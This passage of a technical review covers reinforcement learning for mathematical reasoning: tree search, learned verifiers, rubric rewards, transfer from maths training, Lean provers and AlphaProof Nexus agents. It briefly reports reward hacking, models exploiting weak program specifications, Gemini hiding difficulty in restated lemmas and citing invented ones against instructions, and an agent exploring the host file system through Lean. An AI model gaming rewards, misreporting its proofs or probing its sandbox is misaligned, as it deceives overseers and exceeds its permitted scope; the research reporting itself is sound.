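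AlphaProof also writes its moves as text, so a large vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Lean prunes the search by rejecting invalid tactics immediately and showing when two tactics lead to the same state. A search through English sentences has no comparable check, because a misleading sentence can be as grammatical as a useful one, and two paragraphs with the same content look like different states.

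The value model was the other weak point. It influences every step of the search, so its errors spread, and DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train one that could evaluate small steps. The comparison of GRPO and PPO in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests this is because models that reason at length often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, which makes a partial answer a poor guide to the final result. For example, if a model makes a sign error in its third step and corrects it in the ninth, a value model that rates the third step as hopeless will predict the wrong outcome, even though the error was real. In Lean, the proof state lists everything that remains to be proved, so a value network doesn't have to predict whether the prover will later take back an earlier step.

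Search with a pre-trained value model improved R1's answers, but the researchers failed to create a cycle in which search improves the model and the better model improves the search. They caution that this doesn't show the approach is impossible, and they published no scores for it.

They gave up on *process reward models*, which score individual reasoning steps, for related reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and a learned scorer invited reward hacking. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had reported that scoring steps worked better than scoring only whole solutions, but that result came from a small model and school-style problems, and it apparently didn't hold in larger training runs. Even in Lean, where a step is a tactic, Kim and Yun gained only about a point from rewarding individual steps.

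### Search returns in other forms

*DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training with verifiable rewards. Each node is a reasoning step in ordinary language. Standard Monte Carlo tree search starts from the original question each time it chooses a node to expand, but DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree directly. GPT-f chose among its open goals in a similar way in 2020. DeepSearch then extracts complete solutions from the tree, both right and wrong, with a value for each step. It is a research method and doesn't show that the large general models train this way.

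General reasoning models more often search over whole attempts. R1's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 79.8% for a single answer to 86.7% when a program took the most common of many answers. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model started several agents that explored different ideas in parallel, and the system then chose the best answer. TechCrunch also reports that Google and xAI had released models using the same technique. Comparing only completed attempts avoids the problem of valuing half-finished reasoning. The method is closer to the many independent attempts of whole-proof generators than to AlphaProof's tree search.

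Even in Lean, where values are easier to estimate, tree search is no longer always better. Yao tested general models on 423 program specifications, each requiring code and a proof that the code was correct. An ordinary agent that wrote, checked and revised its work solved 95.0% of them with GPT-5.4 and up to 50 model calls. Yao also compared such agents with a search in which a supervising model could branch from an assistant's entire working history. The search solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks and used fewer tokens, but the ordinary agent did better on the hardest tasks, which seemed to need long uninterrupted work.

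### Learning at test time

AlphaProof can train on variants of a single hard problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). General models have some related methods, but the best-known one works quite differently. It comes from a 2025 paper by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues that is also called *TTRL*. The model answers each test question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. The method generates no variants and has no proof checker. It roughly tripled the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model on the 2024 AIME without using the official answers.

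Agreement among a model's answers is a useful training signal only when the correct answer is already the most common one. If 30% of its answers are right and no single wrong answer exceeds 5%, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes it more common. If instead 25% are right and 40% share the same mistake, training strengthens the mistake. AlphaProof's method gives no reward for an invalid proof, however common, and rewards a valid one even if it appears only once in a thousand attempts.

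Test-time training also works outside mathematics, and the idea is older than AlphaProof. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper cites work on it from 2020 and a 2024 study by Akyürek and colleagues, who applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. For each puzzle, they made new training tasks from the given examples and briefly trained the model on them before it answered. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation puzzles, up to six times the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models. The generated tasks resemble AlphaProof's variants, but the model learned by imitating known solutions rather than by trial and error.

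*Absolute Zero* (2025) tests self-play between a problem-setter and a solver in programming. One language model plays both roles. As the setter, it writes small Python tasks, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. As the solver, it attempts them, and running the code shows whether it succeeded. If the solver succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the setter receives a reward of 1 − p, or 0 when p is 0. The setter therefore receives 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts, and 0 for a task that is impossible or always solved.

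This training used no problems written by people, yet it raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score by about 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests. A Python interpreter checks the answers in place of Lean, and the problem setter adjusts the difficulty as AlphaProof's matchmaker does. Both designs resemble AlphaZero's self-play, so it is more likely that both derive from it than that one borrowed from the other. Like training with Lean, the method is limited mainly by its need for an environment that can execute the task.

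### Substitutes for Lean where no checker exists

No program can verify an essay, a piece of medical advice or a proof written in English, so developers train models to judge them. To reward helpfulness in R1's final training stage, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses. Another model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed. It then trained a reward model on those pairs. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

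Better labels help, but even careful human labels contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, a well-known collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Language models judge more reliably when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference. DeepSeek found this approach robust against reward hacking, but of limited use for long or open-ended writing.

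DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, tackles proofs in ordinary language, which R1's training had left out. Its verifier is a language model that reads a proof, lists the flaws and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first trained it on proofs that experts had graded. A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so another model checks whether the listed flaws are real. With this check in training, the checking model's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, which also learned to assess its own proofs honestly and repair them before submitting.

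False acceptances become a serious problem when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 1% of the attempts at a hard theorem are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those along with 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct proofs and 495 bad ones, so five out of six rewards go to bad proofs. If a proof has to pass two checks with independent errors, only about 25 bad proofs pass, and 80% of the rewards go to correct ones. Repeated checks by the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is smaller. DeepSeek still relied on many verification runs per proof to label new training examples as its proof writer improved.

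With a great deal of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Training with a learned verifier can therefore produce a very capable proof writer, though the verifier can't certify that a particular proof is correct the way Lean can.

*Rubric-based rewards* extend the idea to questions that have no proof at all. The developers write, or have a model write, a list of criteria for each question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer recommends emergency care. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

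r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An answer that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 earns 7/10. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues report that their best version beat training with a single overall score from a judge by more than a quarter, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics and a language model, however, so part of the gain may reflect better performance for that kind of judge and not better medical advice.

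Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and its Olympiad model, told TechCrunch that the company has general-purpose reinforcement learning techniques for skills that are hard to verify, and that these techniques produced its 2025 Olympiad result. He did not explain how they assign rewards, so it is unclear whether they resemble DeepSeek's verifier, rubrics or something else.

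## Does training only on mathematics make a model better at anything else?

Training a general model on mathematics problems in ordinary language often raises its scores in science, logic and programming. The size of the gain depends on the training method, and part of it probably comes from better answering habits instead of new ability. There is much less evidence about training on Lean proofs, and it points slightly against similar gains.

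### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They used four tests in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group they averaged the model's relative gain over its starting model:

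ΔR = mean of (new score − old score) / old score

The *Transferability Index* (TI) expresses a group's gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 40% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 25. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

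The survey's results differed mainly between models trained by reinforcement learning and those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. In the detailed results, all nine supervised models had a negative index on the tasks that need little reasoning, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive index.

The two groups in that comparison differed in more than their training method. All six reinforcement-learning models started from raw base models, while seven of the nine supervised ones started from models already trained to follow instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose. Some had also trained on more than mathematics. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the difference nearly disappears. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, had indices of 15.8 for other reasoning and −6.8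 for the remaining tasks, while LIMO-32B, trained on written solutions, had 16.8 and −6.7.

### The same problems, two ways of training

To remove these differences, Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. For supervised training, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with the right final answer. One version learned from solutions with long visible reasoning and another from short solutions. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 solutions of its own per problem, and the researchers used GRPO to reward correct answers. In both methods, the model went through the problems about one and a half times.

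The table gives scores in percent. The first two tests cover mathematics, the next four cover other kinds of reasoning, and the last four require little reasoning.

| Test | Starting model | Supervised, long solutions | Supervised, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
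| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

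Reinforcement learning improved every score. The gains of 15.1 points in science and 10.9 in programming are the most persuasive evidence of transfer, because the starting model already did reasonably well on those tests and nothing in the training resembled them. Supervised training on the same problems made the model worse at programming, medical questions and all four easier tasks.

The index is less informative than these scores. For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 68.6 for the one trained on long solutions, but applying their formula to their own scores gives about 84 and 86. The model trained on short solutions has the highest index, 741.5, only because it improved so little at mathematics that the formula divides by a small number.

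ACPBench distorts the result further. It accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain in other reasoning after reinforcement learning, because its starting score was so low. Without it, the index falls to about 15 for reinforcement learning, 0 for long solutions and −25 for short ones. Reinforcement learning still scores highest, but the transfer is far smaller than an index near 80 implies. CoQA similarly inflates the index on the easier tasks, which drops from 29 to about 5 without it.

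The jump from 10.7% to more than 65% on ACPBench is also hard to attribute to learning mathematics. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options. The model trained on short solutions made the largest jump, though it had barely improved on the AIME. Probably the starting model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read, and any of the three kinds of training fixed that. The collapse on HaluEval may also be a formatting problem, in this case one that training introduced, since a model that had only forgotten facts would still score much higher than 2.3% by guessing whether a claim is true.

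### Why imitation does more damage

Huan and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point. One measure was the KL divergence between the old and new models' next-token probabilities, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.283 after supervised training on short solutions and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the figures were 0.372 and 0.084.

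For example, when asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 tokens that the starting model would have ranked differently, including the brackets and "formally". A supervised model produced 158 such tokens, many of them "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to deliberate even on a task that didn't require it.

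A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning only strengthens text that the model already produces, whereas supervised training pulls it towards another model's way of writing on every token. The supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may have added to the contrast by changing the model more. Huan and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

The pattern also held when they compared the two methods on the training problems of General-Reasoner, 232,000 questions that cover chemistry and business as well as mathematics. The index for easier tasks was 38.9 after reinforcement learning and −56.6 after supervised training.

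### Five ways of learning mathematics

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five training strategies, using some models they trained themselves and some published ones. They tested each model against a counterpart without the mathematical training. The table shows the number of general reasoning tests on which the mathematically trained model did better.

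| Strategy | Model | Tests improved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 | science knowledge, 47.5% to 54.3% |
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | Rho-Math-7B | 4 of 8 | common sense, 75.8% to 71.0% |
| Supervised training on science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2-7B | 4 of 8 | logic (LogiQA), 37.0% to 33.8% |
| Supervised training on short solutions | two versions of Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 each | science (GPQA), 30.0% to 27.9% and 28.7% |
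| Supervised training on long solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 | logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), 26.4% to 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | SimpleRL-Zero, 7B | 4 of 4 | school science (ARC-c), 59.5% to 70.7% |

Training on short solutions helped least, even though the researchers mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary conversation to stop the model from overfitting to mathematics. The largest gains came from long solutions. LIMO, trained on only 817 examples, all mathematical, improved on every general test.

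LIMO also wrote much longer answers to questions outside mathematics. On GPQA, its average answer grew from 443 tokens to 3,990, and its score rose from 50.0% to 55.1%. On a logic question, the original model followed one line of reasoning to a wrong answer, whereas LIMO rechecked its intermediate steps and recovered from its errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the length of the solutions mattered, using s1.1, a similar model whose 1,000 training examples are mostly mathematical. They had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 420 tokens each and trained a new model on them. The new model beat the starting model on only one of six general tests, whereas the original s1.1 had beaten it on five. The problems were the same, so apparently the habit of working at length transferred and the mathematical content did little by itself.

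This is consistent with the damage Huan and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Zhou and colleagues tested almost only reasoning, where longer deliberation helps. LIMO also started from a model that could already follow instructions and changed it with very few examples.

The results for reinforcement learning were mostly positive but uneven. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA and from 79.8% to 91.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, while its GPQA score stayed at 53.0%. SimpleRL, which adds a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, gained more than 20 points on GPQA but fell from 64.0% to 50.6% on HumanEval. Without that stage, the same 7-billion-parameter model rose to 67.1% on HumanEval. The supervised stage is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to confirm it.

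Smaller supervised studies have conflicting results on whether training on mathematics helps with programming. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), training on mathematics lowered a model's code score by 1.05 points, while training on code raised its mathematics score by 9.4. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested whether models can work out the type of a program, such as "takes a list and returns a number". Training on mathematics consistently improved performance on this task, whereas training on code had mixed effects and lowered one Qwen model's score by 4.79 points. Training on mathematics may help models reason about code more than it helps them write it.

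*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* also reports that several models trained only to sort texts into categories got better at grade-school arithmetic problems. Evidently, a score can rise after training that teaches nothing about the subject of the test, which is a reason for caution about all such results.

### New ability or ability drawn out?

Every model in these experiments was trained on a huge amount of general text before its mathematical training began. Qwen3-14B-Base must have acquired its knowledge of graduate chemistry from that text, and training on 47,000 mathematics problems must have made it better at using that knowledge. The experiments therefore cannot show what would happen to a model trained only on mathematics from the start.

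One reply to this objection is that the experiments match the usual case, since most of the strong Lean provers started from general language models. The objection still matters for AlphaProof and NanoProof, which started from scratch and have little broad knowledge for the training to draw on.

A more far-reaching objection is that reinforcement learning creates no ability even in mathematics and only makes the model choose its good answers more often. The small changes that Huan and colleagues measured are consistent with this. So is LIMO, since 817 examples are too few to teach general logic. The results of Zhou and colleagues allow another comparison. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exists in a raw version, in a version they tested after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and in the developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version:

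| Test | Raw model | After mathematical reinforcement learning | Ordinary instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 54.8 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 53.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| ARC-c | 79.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval | 79.8 | 91.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mathematics brought the model to about the level that ordinary instruction tuning reaches. If developers would do instruction tuning anyway, they would have got much of the apparent transfer without special training on mathematics. This comparison is only rough evidence, because instruction tuning usually includes some mathematics too.

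The two explanations make different predictions when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 5% to 60% per attempt, a twelvefold increase. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model would still solve about 96% of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), so the trained model can solve few that the starting model couldn't. If training creates ability, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model fails no matter how many attempts it gets.

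Expert iteration enabled Polu and colleagues' model to prove six inequalities that it couldn't prove before, a small example of training creating an ability. That ability stayed within mathematics, however, and it's difficult to run the same test on the transfer results. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time, so the multiple-choice tests of science and planning can't show what a model could do with many attempts. Programming tests would work better, because a program can check the code by running it and a lucky guess rarely passes.

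Another reason for doubt is that some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when trained on rewards that carry no information about which answers are right. Such rewards can't teach correct reasoning, so the training can only make the model rely more on habits it picked up in pretraining, such as working through a problem step by step or clearly marking the final answer. Most of the models above belong to the Qwen family, so some of their gains could have the same source.

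Transfer isn't confined to Qwen, though, so it isn't just a quirk of one developer's data. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL, which started from a Meta model, had indices of 88.5 for other reasoning and 76.1 for the easier tasks, compared with 10.0 and 11.4 for the corresponding 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results don't show that the rewards taught the Llama model anything new, since a raw model from any developer can have unused abilities. To test that, researchers would have to train a second copy with uninformative rewards and count only the difference between the two as learning.

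Even if training only draws out ability the model already has, users get more correct answers on the first attempt. Whether training also creates new ability matters mostly for predicting what longer training would do. Gains could continue if it does, but should otherwise level off once the model uses its existing knowledge well.

### Does training on Lean proofs transfer?

All the experiments so far used mathematics in ordinary language. Skill in writing Lean proofs might carry over less well, because they are further from ordinary reasoning, or better, because rewarding only proofs that Lean accepts is stricter than rewarding correct final answers.

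*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a Lean prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, with the model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The paper found that with suitable prompts the prover could still solve problems in ordinary language.

| Test | Starting model | Lean prover |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
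| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, 4 attempts | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse throughout, and extra attempts didn't close the gap. Liang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, which they say teaches a model to break goals into trivial pieces and leave them to automatic tactics when the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof.

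The comparison can't support that explanation. "Distill" in the prover's name indicates that it learned by imitating a larger prover's output. This is supervised training, which harmed models so much in Huan and colleagues' experiments. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 5.7 points is less than two problems, although the MATH result points the same way. The table does show that one model lost some of its skill at ordinary mathematics when it was trained as a prover, but kept most of it.

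To see how a prover trained by reinforcement learning reasons, Liang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a problem from the 2019 Olympiad, which asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). A person would look for structure, for example by showing that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which forces f to be linear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed doing this. In three samples, the prover instead substituted dozens of values into the equation and passed the results to Lean's automatic procedures, without success. It also tended to ignore useful lemmas that the researchers had proved and placed before the theorem.

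Two benchmark papers report similar weaknesses in specialised provers. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reflects on its mistakes less effectively than a general model, and raises the possibility that its specialised training is the cause. *Construction-Verification* (2026) finds that specialised provers match or beat general models on standard theorems but do worse on applied mathematics, where the model has to construct a definition or a solution before proving anything about it. It attributes this to intensive training on proofs, which it says eroded the models' ability to follow instructions. Neither paper isolates the training as the cause, but the pattern resembles what supervised training did to Qwen3-14B.

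Ren and colleagues conclude that the gap between formal and informal reasoning is narrowing, because their prover solved 6 of 15 AIME problems in Lean while DeepSeek-V3 solved 8 in ordinary language by majority vote. But the prover was given the correct answer to each problem and only had to prove it, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answer. Because the tasks differ, the result doesn't show whether Lean training made the model better or worse at ordinary mathematics.

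*FormalMATH* (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from ordinary language to Lean. With up to 3,200 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 51.7% of problems when it reasoned in its own words, 51.2% when it also received a solution in ordinary language, and 49.8% with neither. The solutions it received often left out parameters and case distinctions that Lean requires. The differences are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of reasoning are less compatible than one might expect.

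Formal proofs need not damage a model if the training also includes other material. *From Informal to Formal* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on each of two general instruction datasets, with and without added examples in five formal languages, including Lean. Adding the formal examples raised the average score over five tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming from 55.0% to 55.8% with the better dataset, and from 39.5% to 41.5% with the other. The second gain came entirely from a 12-point jump on HumanEval, and the other four scores fell slightly on average. The formal examples therefore did little harm or good outside their own field. A later paper, *LeanPRM* (2026), uses Lean to supervise a model that checks proofs in ordinary language.

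### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. A decisive experiment would start from one general model and a set of problems that exist both in ordinary language and as carefully checked Lean statements. Researchers would then train separate copies with the same number of attempts:

1. One copy writes Lean proofs, and Lean's verdict supplies the reward.
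2. A second solves the same problems in ordinary language and earns rewards for correct answers.
3. Another writes Lean proofs but receives rewards unrelated to whether they are valid.
4. The last imitates finished Lean proofs without reinforcement learning.

A general model may write so little valid Lean at first that every attempt fails. All four copies would therefore need the same short introduction to the language. The researchers would then test them on ordinary mathematics, logic, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt would include a few worked examples so that the copies don't lose marks just because an answer format is unfamiliar.

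If the first copy did better than the third in logic and science, it would have learned something from Lean's verdicts that transfers. Equal gains would suggest that any training at all draws out the ability. If the fourth copy got worse while the first held steady, imitation would have caused the losses Liang and colleagues found.

The experiment needs large tests, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points on 30 questions and about 2 on 500. It also needs several runs and at least two model families, given the doubts about Qwen. The controlled experiments by Huan et al. and Zhou et al. used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest general models.

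### From theorems to correct programs

Proving that a program meets its specification is the task closest to proving a mathematical theorem, because Lean can check both proofs. It also brings new difficulties. For example, averaging two whole numbers a and b is trivial in mathematics, but a program that computes a + b with 32-bit numbers can overflow, so the proof must also show that the sum stays within range. Tan adds that models have far fewer verified programs to learn from than formal mathematical proofs.

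Developers have mostly dealt with this by training on programs directly. Tan applied GRPO to programs in Dafny. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the increase came from models exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Goedel-Code-Prover (2026) trains a model to break verification goals into lemmas that Lean's kernel can check. Both projects applied a training method from theorem proving to programs, so they don't show whether a model trained only on theorems would have improved at programs.

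The October 2026 work on real software doesn't answer this question either, because it used a general model without any further training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that lets Anthropic's Fable 5 delegate lemmas to copies of itself, more than 300 of them for the hardest proofs. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems and settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of verified programs.

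They then built a harder test. A model wrote solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, a language used for real software, and a translator turned them into Lean. Another agent wrote claims about each program, for example that it never fails or that its output stays within certain bounds. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 such claims (52.7%) within 30 minutes each.

The drop from more than 99% to 52.7% doesn't measure how badly mathematical skill transfers, because the new claims may be harder than Putnam problems and Fable 5 had trained on far more than mathematics. A direct test would give the same claims about programs to a prover before and after a round of training on theorems alone. The new tasks would suit this test well because their specifications are recent and Lean can check every result.

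## Do specialised provers still matter beside general models?

Specialised provers can still save money and time on some hard problems, but the strongest general models no longer need one to prove difficult theorems in Lean. EasyProver solved nearly all of PutnamBench with a general model and no separate prover. Google DeepMind made the most direct comparison by running agents with and without AlphaProof on the same open problems.

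### AlphaProof Nexus with and without AlphaProof

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, described AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents that write Lean proofs. They built four, all on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model:

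- Agent A, the basic agent, runs several copies of Gemini that share nothing. Each copy edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a complete proof, the copy leaves comments in the file about what it learned, and its next session starts from there.
- Agent B can also send unproved subgoals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
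- Agent C keeps a shared collection of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks them, and the copies of Gemini mostly continue from the best ones.
- Agent D has both AlphaProof and the shared collection.

The difference between A and B therefore isolates what AlphaProof contributes.

The researchers used agent D for their large search because, when they planned it, simple agents had done poorly on competition problems. They ran it on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, which volunteers had stated in Lean for *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of unsolved problems. Agent D solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes the 344 unsuccessful searches, each of which could run for up to 3,000 sessions.

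Agent D also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first terms of its sequence.

The researchers then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems that agent D had solved:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
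| Basic agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with AlphaProof as a tool | 0 |
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

Solving these problems required a strong general model but not AlphaProof. AlphaProof didn't make up for a weaker general model, since Gemini 3.0 Flash failed with or without it.

The comparison has two gaps. First, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof as a plain tree search, using about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The most extensive test-time training that Hubert and colleagues reported used up to 500 TPU-days, almost 200 times as many chip-hours, so AlphaProof's strongest mode remains untested on these problems. Second, the nine problems are the ones agent D had already solved, so the results don't show how many of the other 344 the basic agent might have solved.

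### What AlphaProof saved

AlphaProof looks slightly better in the cost comparison. For agents A and B, the researchers ran 100 separate attempts at each problem and grouped them into batches of up to ten. As with pass@k, a batch succeeded if any attempt in it did. Its cost covered every attempt up to the moment of the first success.

Agents A and B performed about equally on four of the six problems the paper discusses in detail, and B was more efficient on the other two, 12(ii) and 125. Agent D cost between a half and a fifth as much as A or B on problems 138 and 125, but was only about half as cost-efficient on the rest. AlphaProof can't be the whole reason for D's advantage on the hardest problems, because B had it too. The published costs leave out AlphaProof's own computation, about $60 per problem, but adding it doesn't change the ranking by more than the margin of error.

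Problem 125 illustrates how the two systems divide the work. Let A be the set of sums of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and B the same for powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is whether the numbers formed by adding a member of A to a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets.

Agent D proved that they don't. Its argument relies on powers of 3 close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. These add up to 206, so no sum lies between 207 and 242. Similar gaps occur at larger scales, and the proof combines them to show that the share can be as small as one likes.

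In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, the general model Gemini did the planning and the specialised prover AlphaProof filled in steps that were already small enough for it to prove. AlphaProof proved three of the first four subgoals in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all of the difficulty. Gemini split that subgoal into three lemmas, which stated that suitable pairs of powers exist, that gaps appear near them, and that the conclusion follows. AlphaProof proved all three in under three minutes.

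In many failed attempts, however, Gemini put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target, even when the researchers' instructions forbade this. It also treated lemmas as known results and left them unproved, but some of these turned out to be invented. A reader might miss such gaps in an ordinary-language proof, but in Lean the placeholder `sorry` marks them.

A problem's age is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Problem 12 dates from 1970, and several mathematicians had made partial progress on it. After DeepMind shared its solutions, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered the same two questions.

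Later projects have mostly started from the simple design. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark from August, gives its agent a command line, a text editor, Lean and computer algebra software, but no specialised prover. Attempts usually end when they reach the spending limit, which is $50 per conjecture on the full set. *LEAP* (2026) also builds agents around general models. *h1* (2026), from October, reports solving five of the six problems in DeepMind's main cost comparison. Every attempt at the sixth, problem 125, hit Lean's time limits, so the more elaborate agent still has the advantage on that problem. The researchers noticed the model using Lean to explore the computer's file system and, to keep it from wasting its budget, told it the environment was isolated.

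### Competitions and whole papers

Competition results no longer separate specialised provers from general models well, because the scores are too close. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and Ju and colleagues report that two other agents, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

PutnamBench is larger, with 672 problems, but provers have solved nearly all of them. EasyProver missed only three, and Logical Intelligence claims that its Aleph prover missed none. Solving the last few problems is weak evidence of ability, and the systems used different amounts of computation. Natural-language solutions to old Putnam problems are also easy to find, and a general model may have read many of them during pretraining. Its task would then be closer to translating known solutions into formal proofs than to discovering proofs itself.

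At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in Lean, while OpenAI's experimental model and Gemini Deep Think reached it with proofs in ordinary language. So general models were already as good as a specialised prover at finding Olympiad proofs, though their proofs were not formally verified.

A result from June 2026 favours general agents more clearly. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports an attempt to translate two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean, including every definition and intermediate result. Its system formalised all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines, with no gaps. Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent available for comparison, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

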